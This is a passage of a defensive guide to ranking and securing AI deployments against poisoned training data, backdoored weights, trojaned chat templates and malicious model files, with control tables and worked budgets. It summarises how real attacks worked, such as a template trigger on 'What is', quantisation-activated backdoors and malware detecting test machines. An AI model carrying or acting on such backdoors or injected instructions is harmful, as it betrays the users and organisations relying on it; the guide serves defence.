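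According to the analysis, corrupting a model through its training data takes significant effort, partly because developers' methods tend to make models more resistant. The agencies also warn that a corrupted model could be particularly dangerous in health or physical security. The 250-document experiment, published later in 2025, casts doubt on whether simple backdoors take that much effort, though the agencies' view may still hold for more harmful behaviour. Their warning about health is consistent with the diagnostic model's place in tier 1.

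The agencies also call a break-in at the hosting system a plausible and critical route of attack. The five questions don't cover this, because someone who controls the server can change any model on it. An organisation whose servers differ greatly in security should add a question about them.

ANSSI recommends that organisations "limit" the use of AI to automate critical actions on other systems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which co-signed the advice, summarises it in *Joint guidance on building trust in artificial intelligence* with the stricter word "prohibiting". The insurer could use the coding agent with safeguards under the original wording, but could not let it carry out critical actions at all under the Canadian wording. The original is the better guide to what the agencies agreed.

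### What practitioners said about their own exposure

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI how an outsider could reach their data and models. Of these, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible. Only 4.7% described a system in which an outsider could reach both the training data and the model's inputs, as a standard backdoor attack requires.

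The 4.7% figure leaves out attackers who publish a model that already contains a backdoor, so it is not a reliable estimate of an organisation's chance of being exposed. Of the respondents, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none. "Not accessible" can also be misleading, because at least 42% of the respondents with closed training data said that some of it came from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it before collection.

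The survey also covered whether researchers assume attackers have too much power. In an earlier review of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacks in 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Taking 10% to 30% of training data from public sources was the least common practice among respondents, most of whom took either a large share or none. The criticism applies less to recent experiments, because the poisoned documents, fine-tuning examples and ControlNet images in the table of cases made up 2% of the training data or less, but it still applies to federated attacks that need control of 10% of the clients.

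Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between respondents' knowledge of AI security and the access they allowed to their data or models. A team with good security training should therefore still answer the questionnaire, because its knowledge may not have affected who has write access.

The figures come from mid-2023, before coding agents were widely used. About three quarters of the respondents' employers had headquarters in Europe or North America, and 70 people completed only part of the survey. The answers are self-reported, so they can't include routes that respondents didn't know about, and the paper acknowledges that real exposure may be higher as a result.

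### A numerical index

A single number would be easier to put in a report to a board. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, propose one, in which a higher score means that a system is more ready for use:

LSRI = Φ × (1 − Σ wᵢ × fᵢ)

Each fᵢ is a risk score from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The six scores cover response time, capacity, regulatory compliance, model size, update frequency and cost. The paper gives them equal weight by default. Φ, the security term, starts at 1 and falls as tests find more violations, such as successful prompt injections.

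One worked example passes every security audit. Its six risk scores add up to 1.30:

1 × (1 − 1.30 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.78

The other example follows injected instructions in 24% of tests, so Φ is 0.76. Its risk scores add up to 2.81:

0.76 × (1 − 2.81 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.40

The paper calls the first system ready for deployment and the second risky. But the second would score only 0.53 even if every injection failed, mainly because it is expensive, seldom updated and poorly compliant. If the first system had the 24% injection rate, it would score 0.60, so the index would rank a system that attackers can hijack above one where every injection failed.

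A hidden backdoor would not affect the score if the tests never included its trigger. If someone poisoned the first system with such a backdoor, the tests would find no violations, Φ would stay at 1, and the system would still score 0.78.

The index also counts frequent updates as a reason for confidence, with a target of two a day. But each update also adds a risk of poisoning, because someone could have altered the new file. Mir2k's attack began when the publisher updated a template in models that were already online.

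Ahi and colleagues state that the index is not calibrated to the probability of real incidents, and they propose separate checks on a model's origin, including signatures on its weights. Those checks would catch a file altered after the developer signed it. The index may be useful for its stated purpose of testing how a system handles heavy use, but it cannot show which models are most likely to be poisoned.

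### Whether anyone can score a hidden attack

A sceptic could object that a ranking like this can never be proved wrong. Nobody has publicly confirmed a backdoor in the weights of a released model, so nobody can check whether tier 1 deployments contain more backdoors than tier 3 ones. If no attack comes to light, supporters can credit the ranking or say that the backdoor is still hidden. Meanwhile, staff have spent time on the ranking that they could have spent on preventing phishing or password theft, which certainly occur.

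Asking practitioners wouldn't settle the matter. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but had to discard the answers because they clustered around 50 on a scale from 1 to 100, as they might if people were guessing.

Much of this objection is right. The tiers do not estimate how many models are poisoned or show how much an organisation should spend on defending against poisoning compared with other threats. They only help it decide which models to check first, and it has to check them in some order anyway. The usual alternatives are to start with the newest model or the one somebody is worried about, and neither is better supported by evidence.

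The ranking also doesn't depend entirely on hidden attacks. Attacks through unknown sources are already public, and deployments can cause harm without being attacked. A coding agent can delete the wrong files by mistake, and a diagnostic model can miss a disease because it learned from too few cases. The consequence is the same as if the model had been poisoned, so time spent on high-consequence deployments is useful even if nobody ever tries to poison them.

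An organisation can also test parts of the scheme. If two people answer the questions separately for the same deployments and often reach different tiers, the definitions are too vague. A security team can put a harmless backdoor in a test copy of a model, or an extra adapter in a test folder, and see whether the staff who review that deployment find it. If they miss it in a deployment with low answers for fine-tuning access and model type, at least one of those answers is probably too low.

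## Which controls to put in place first

Few organisations can apply every control to every model. Simple checks on files and packages should come first, because attackers have already used malicious files and packages. Limits on what a model can do should come next, because they reduce the harm from attacks that nobody detects. An organisation that customises its models then needs to check the training data and the models' behaviour. Backdoor scanners take more work and miss many backdoors, so they are worth using only for tier 1 deployments.

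The table shows what each control can do about five kinds of attack. "Stops" means the control prevents some attacks, "finds" means it may reveal one, "limits" means it reduces the harm, and "traces" means it helps people work out afterwards which models are affected. A dash means little or no effect.

| Control | Malicious file | Poisoned pre-training | Backdoored weights | Poisoned fine-tuning | Hostile federated client |
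|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with approved hashes | Stops | – | Stops | Stops | – |
| Formats that cannot run code | Stops | – | – | – | – |
| Isolation, with outbound traffic blocked | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Limits on unreviewed output | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Rollback and incident plan | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Control of who contributes training data | – | – | – | Stops | Stops |
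| Tests after every customisation | Finds | Finds | Finds | Finds | Finds |
| Signatures | Stops | – | Stops | Stops | – |
| AIBOM | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces |
| Supplier contracts | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces | Traces |
| Backdoor scanners | – | Finds | Finds | Finds | Finds |

Nothing in the table stops poisoned pre-training, because that attack is over before the organisation receives the model.

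### An inventory with approved hashes

Each inventory entry should give the publishing account, the exact version, a hash of every file, the packages that load the model, and the person responsible for it. The server then rejects any file whose hash is not on the approved list, a practice known as pinning.

Pinning would have kept Mir2k's altered template off a server that had downloaded the model before 26 November, but that earlier file already contained the trojan. Pinning preserves whatever staff approved, so staff have to check a file's template and look for surplus data before they approve it.

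A list of hashes also lets staff check all their models against a published warning in minutes. KIberblick identified the copy on Ollama by comparing hashes, without downloading it.

Hashing a model while it downloads can add much less time than hashing it afterwards. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) measured model delivery on KServe, a platform for running models on clusters of servers. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. For a 140 GB model that took 40.7 minutes to download, hashing could add under three seconds during the download or more than 20 minutes afterwards.

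The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that users verify a model after download and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the file in between. If the second check takes too long for a very large model, the organisation can run it less often and tightly restrict who can write to the model's folder.

### File formats and isolation

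Refusing pickle files and leaving trust_remote_code off takes almost no time, and it blocks the simplest way for a model to run code when it loads. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule an organisation can apply whatever a model's signature shows. The main work is converting older models that exist only as pickle files, which someone has to do on an isolated machine.

黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, reports a warning from Spectrum Security that safetensors, a safer file format, prevents surplus data but not poisoned chat templates. The organisation can replace the supplied template with its own version, based on the original developer's. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* describes a template that marks user text as untrusted. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised refusal rates for jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training)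 by an average of 12.5% across seven models, without worsening performance on harmless prompts.

Isolation means loading a new model on a machine that holds no passwords or customer data and can contact only approved addresses. This can stop malware that depends on the network, as the fake Privacy Filter did. According to The Hacker News, its script fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and more files from a second address, then sent stolen data to a third. On a machine that could not reach the text-sharing site, the attack would have failed when the script tried to fetch its command.

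Many model servers have permission to contact Hugging Face, and the false Llama model that JFrog found sent stolen keys there. The organisation can close this gap by downloading models through one separate machine, so that it can leave Hugging Face off the servers' approved list. It can also allow an application that uses a hosted model to contact only the model's provider. A compromised package such as LiteLLM could still read passwords or alter replies, but sending anything out would be much harder.

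Staff should not treat a test run that shows nothing suspicious as proof that a file is safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the malware looked for signs of a virtual machine, where people often run such tests.

These measures take network staff a few days to set up, and every new address needs approval. They also protect against ordinary intrusions. In Infosecurity Magazine's article on the diffusers flaws, Jeremy Powell of the software company Sumo Logic recommends the "unglamorous" measures: controlling outbound traffic, separating networks and handling passwords carefully.

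### Limits on what the model can do

A limit on a model's permissions works the same way whether the fault came from a web page, an adapter or a hostile hospital. Suppose the insurer's payment model may approve claims of up to £200 without a clerk, and no more than 50 a day:

£200 × 50 = £10,000

The insurer knows that a poisoned model could approve at most £10,000 of false claims in a day, even though it still doesn't know how likely a backdoor is. The payment software has to enforce both limits, because a poisoned model might ignore them if they were only in its instructions.

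The simplest way to limit an agent is to require approval before it runs a command. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that timdedid's templates activated whenever a user typed "What is", so an agent with shell access could have tried to download the attacker's script the first time a user typed those words. 黃 advises users to turn off automatic execution. But if an agent proposed 300 commands a day and each took ten seconds to read, a programmer would spend 50 minutes a day approving them, and would probably soon stop reading them.

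Removing permissions that the agent doesn't need is safer. The insurer's coding agent could work on a copy of the code, install packages only from an approved internal collection, and have no access to live systems. Programmers would then need to approve only the transfer of finished code out of the copy. This takes a few days to set up and makes the agent less convenient.

Nobody has measured how much harm these limits prevent in poisoned systems. They should help because an agent cannot use access it does not have, but they help less when the harm comes through something the model must be allowed to do. The shopping agent in the chat-template experiments needed the customer's card details for its normal work, so a spending limit would not have prevented the theft, but blocking every address except the shop's would have.

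### Rollback and an incident plan

The organisation should keep the last approved version of each model, along with its adapter, template and software; the main cost is storage. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Infosecurity Magazine that teams should back up model weights as rigorously as databases.

Rollback helps only if the older version is clean. If the base model contained a backdoor, every saved version may contain it. The plan therefore needs an alternative, such as a model from another developer or a return to manual work, and staff should practise switching to it.

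Malicious code calls for a different response, because replacing the model does not recover stolen passwords. As Infosecurity Magazine reports, HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter to treat the computer as fully compromised. The company's advice was to:

1. Isolate the computer, and log in to nothing from it until someone has wiped it.
2. Replace every password and access key stored on it.
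3. End open browser sessions, since stolen session cookies can let an attacker bypass a second login step.
4. Block the attacker's known addresses, and search old network records for other computers that contacted them.

Writing and rehearsing a plan like this might take a small organisation one or two days.

### Training data and tests after customisation

An organisation that fine-tunes models needs to control who can add training examples, because a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to create a backdoor. Besides limits per contributor and a hash of the approved dataset, OWASP's *Development-time threats* recommends storing data in separate areas, so that the people who collect it cannot change it once training staff have it. It also recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to an agent's instructions and settings.

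A company with two technical staff cannot fill three separate roles, but one person can approve the other's changes. These controls miss poisoned examples that look normal, and they don't protect the data used to train the base model. In a federated project, a hospital can apply them to its own records but not to another member's.

Tests should cover the exact combination of components that will run, including any quantised copy, because conversion can activate hidden behaviour. *Mind the Gap* tested such an attack on GGUF files, using three models and nine kinds of conversion. The attack increased insecure code by up to 88.7 percentage points, planted content by up to 85.0, and refusals of harmless requests by up to 30.1.

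A useful test set includes ordinary tasks, questions on the subjects that matter most to the organisation, and prompts that mention it by name. Staff can build one in a day or two and reuse it after every change. They should run each prompt several times and compare the answers with those from the previous version. These tests will usually miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but they would probably have exposed the one triggered by "What is".

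### What signatures prove

A hash is useful only if the organisation got it from a trustworthy source. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the model and the posted hash. A digital signature prevents this, because the attacker would also need the publisher's secret key.

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher lists the files with a hash of each, then signs the whole list. The list can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets. To check a model, the customer decides which publisher to trust, verifies the signature, and recomputes the hashes. The check takes a few commands with a free tool.

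The standard works only if publishers sign everything that affects the model's behaviour. Arif and colleagues observe that open hubs rarely do so, because developers expect to keep editing templates and configuration files.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its NIM software checks hashes automatically, but customers have to verify the signature in a separate step, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. Kliukovkin has proposed automatic checks for KServe, but the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared.

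Adoption elsewhere is less clear. HiddenLayer, whose staff helped to write the standard, says NVIDIA's catalogue and Google's Kaggle are actively adopting it. But OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes the work at Kaggle as an experiment and a prototype. In that prototype, the hub signs each model with the identity of the account that uploaded it, so Mir2k's models would have received valid signatures in Mir2k's name.

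A signature identifies a model's publisher and shows that nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the software company SolarWinds distributed malware in updates that carried the company's valid signature.

Quantised models create another gap, because the developer's signature on the full-precision weights does not cover a re-packager's smaller file. Even if the re-packager signs that file, the signature does not prove that the file was made from the developer's weights. The customer could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, but only if the re-packager recorded how they did it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none of the 198 suitable ones recorded enough detail to do this.

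The result of 0 out of 198 measures record-keeping, and many of these files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai worked on four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. They reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor after supplying one missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights. Reproducing a file exactly would still not reveal the attack in *Mind the Gap*, because there the conversion is done correctly and the fault is in the original weights.

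An organisation should check signatures where they exist and prefer publishers who sign their models. It shouldn't reject every unsigned model, because that would leave it with few models to choose from.

### AIBOMs and contracts

An AIBOM lets staff search for every model trained on a dataset known to be poisoned, but it cannot reveal undiscovered poisoning.

Public information fills only part of an AIBOM. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one automatically for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average score for completeness was 54.3 out of 100. That figure is generous, because every AIBOM got full marks for basic fields such as its format and version number, which were worth 20 points. Other fields were much emptier:

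| Information | Models that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 (73%) |
| Datasets | 38,542 (39%) |
| A meaningful description | 211 (0.2%) |

The score also measures only whether fields are filled in, so an attacker could get a high score by entering false information in every field. Generating AIBOMs from public pages takes little effort, but an organisation that wants to know where a vendor's data came from will have to ask the vendor.

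A contract can require the vendor to answer questions, report incidents promptly and give warning before changing a hosted model. If the provider offers dated versions, the customer can choose one and test its successor before switching. This is the closest equivalent to pinning for a model whose files the customer cannot access. Negotiation might take a day or two for each supplier. A small customer of a large provider may have to accept standard terms, in which case the time is better spent on limiting what the model can do.

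### The case for more detection and provenance

A critic could object that this order prioritises defences against the attacks that are easiest to see, since a successful backdoor may never appear in a list of known incidents, and that limits on output defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Provenance (records of who made each part of a model and from what) might also do more good overall, because one developer who signs a model helps all its users. Maruseac, quoted in OpenSSF's case study, argues that if every claim about a model were tamper-proof and tied to an identity, investigators could inspect the supply chain immediately after an incident.

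The main reason to put limits on output second is that they reduce the harm from a backdoor even if nobody has found it. A scanner helps only if it finds the backdoor. Current scanners work well on some laboratory backdoors but miss others entirely, so a clean result would seldom justify giving a model more freedom.

Limits remove some of the benefit of automation. Where an organisation cannot accept that loss, as with a diagnostic model that clears medical scans by itself, testing and scanning should get more of the budget. This is why such deployments are in tier 1.

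The argument for provenance is strongest for developers and hubs, because they can sign a model once for everyone. A customer can't create a history that the developer never recorded, but it can check existing signatures, which takes minutes, and ask for signatures when it chooses a supplier.

Better tools would change the order. If independent tests showed that a scanner could find backdoors made by attackers who knew how it worked, scanning would belong near the top. If hubs verified signatures by default and tied them to known developers, customers could spend less time checking where files came from.

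### A small firm with ten staff-days

Both of the following examples are invented, and the times are rough estimates.

An accountancy firm uses one hosted model to draft emails and another to enter invoices in its accounts. It also summarises confidential documents with a downloaded model that a volunteer converted to GGUF format. The firm has ten staff-days to put controls in place.

| Task | Days |
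|---|---|
| List all models, accounts, packages and API keys, and record hashes | 1.5 |
| Replace the volunteer's file with one the firm converts from the developer's weights | 1 |
| Move the downloaded model to a separate machine and block its outbound traffic | 2 |
| Fix package versions and reduce what each API key can do | 1 |
| Send invoices above £500 to a person, and stop the model from changing bank details | 2 |
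| Build a test set and run it on all three models | 1.5 |
| Write and rehearse an incident plan | 1 |
| Total | 10 |

The first four tasks protect against attacks like those of 2026. The invoice limits get two days because they protect against every kind of poisoning and against ordinary mistakes.

The firm does not scan for backdoors or ask for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and it accepts its providers' standard contracts. Its only protections against poisoned pre-training are the limits and a few tests. A backdoor that altered invoices below £500 could go unnoticed until someone reconciled the accounts, so checking a few small invoices each month would be a good use of the next half-day.

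### A hospital with forty staff-days

One of the five hospitals in the diagnostic project has 40 staff-days for the year. The model clears 60 scans a day without a radiologist. A quick recheck takes two minutes, so over 250 working days, rechecking every cleared scan would take

60 × 2 minutes × 250 = 500 hours, or 62.5 eight-hour days

That is more than the whole budget. Rechecking one scan in five would take 12.5 days.

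| Task | Days |
|---|---|
| Record hashes and keep copies of every model version and the training software | 2 |
| Restrict access to the training server and require a second person to approve changes | 5 |
| Inspect the hospital's own records and any data source shared with other members | 6 |
| Test four new versions on patient records kept out of training | 4 |
| Recheck one cleared scan in five | 12.5 |
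| Agree with the consortium on incident reports and the right to withdraw | 3 |
| Run a backdoor scanner and investigate the results | 4 |
| Plan and rehearse a return to manual reading | 3.5 |
| Total | 40 |

Suppose a backdoor made the model miss disease in ten patients during the year. The chance that the rechecks would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

So the hospital would probably get a warning. But on average, it would not recheck the scans of eight of the ten patients, so the consequence remains high and the model stays in tier 1. If the hospital can't accept that, it should let the model clear fewer scans until it can recheck them all.

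The hospital spends four days on the scanner because the deployment is in tier 1 and scanners exist for image classifiers, though the scanner might still miss a backdoor. The hospital also cannot inspect updates from the other four members, because the consortium uses secure aggregation. Changing that would need every member's agreement and probably legal advice, and neither fits in this budget.

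### When to assess a deployment again

An assessment covers one combination of files, people and permissions, so it is out of date as soon as any of them changes.

Staff should reassess a model when a new version is released, even if the publisher describes the change as minor. Mir2k, for example, activated the trojans already in its models by editing their templates. Staff should also reassess when there is a new quantised copy, a major update to the loading software, or notice that a hosted model has changed. They should repeat the file checks and rerun the test set before they approve the new hash.

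A new adapter creates a different model even though the base file is the same, so staff need to check who published the adapter and test the combination. They should do the same when they merge or remove one.

A new participant is another party with write access, whether it is a hospital joining the consortium, a contractor who writes training examples, or a new owner of the company that supplies the model. The organisation should revisit its answers on source, fine-tuning access and federated training, because any of them may have changed.

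Wider permissions are the easiest change to overlook, because they leave every hash unchanged. A clerk may stop reading drafts, or a programmer may give an agent access to a live database to save time. The person named in the inventory should have to approve any such change before it takes effect, and should ask staff every few months how they use the model.
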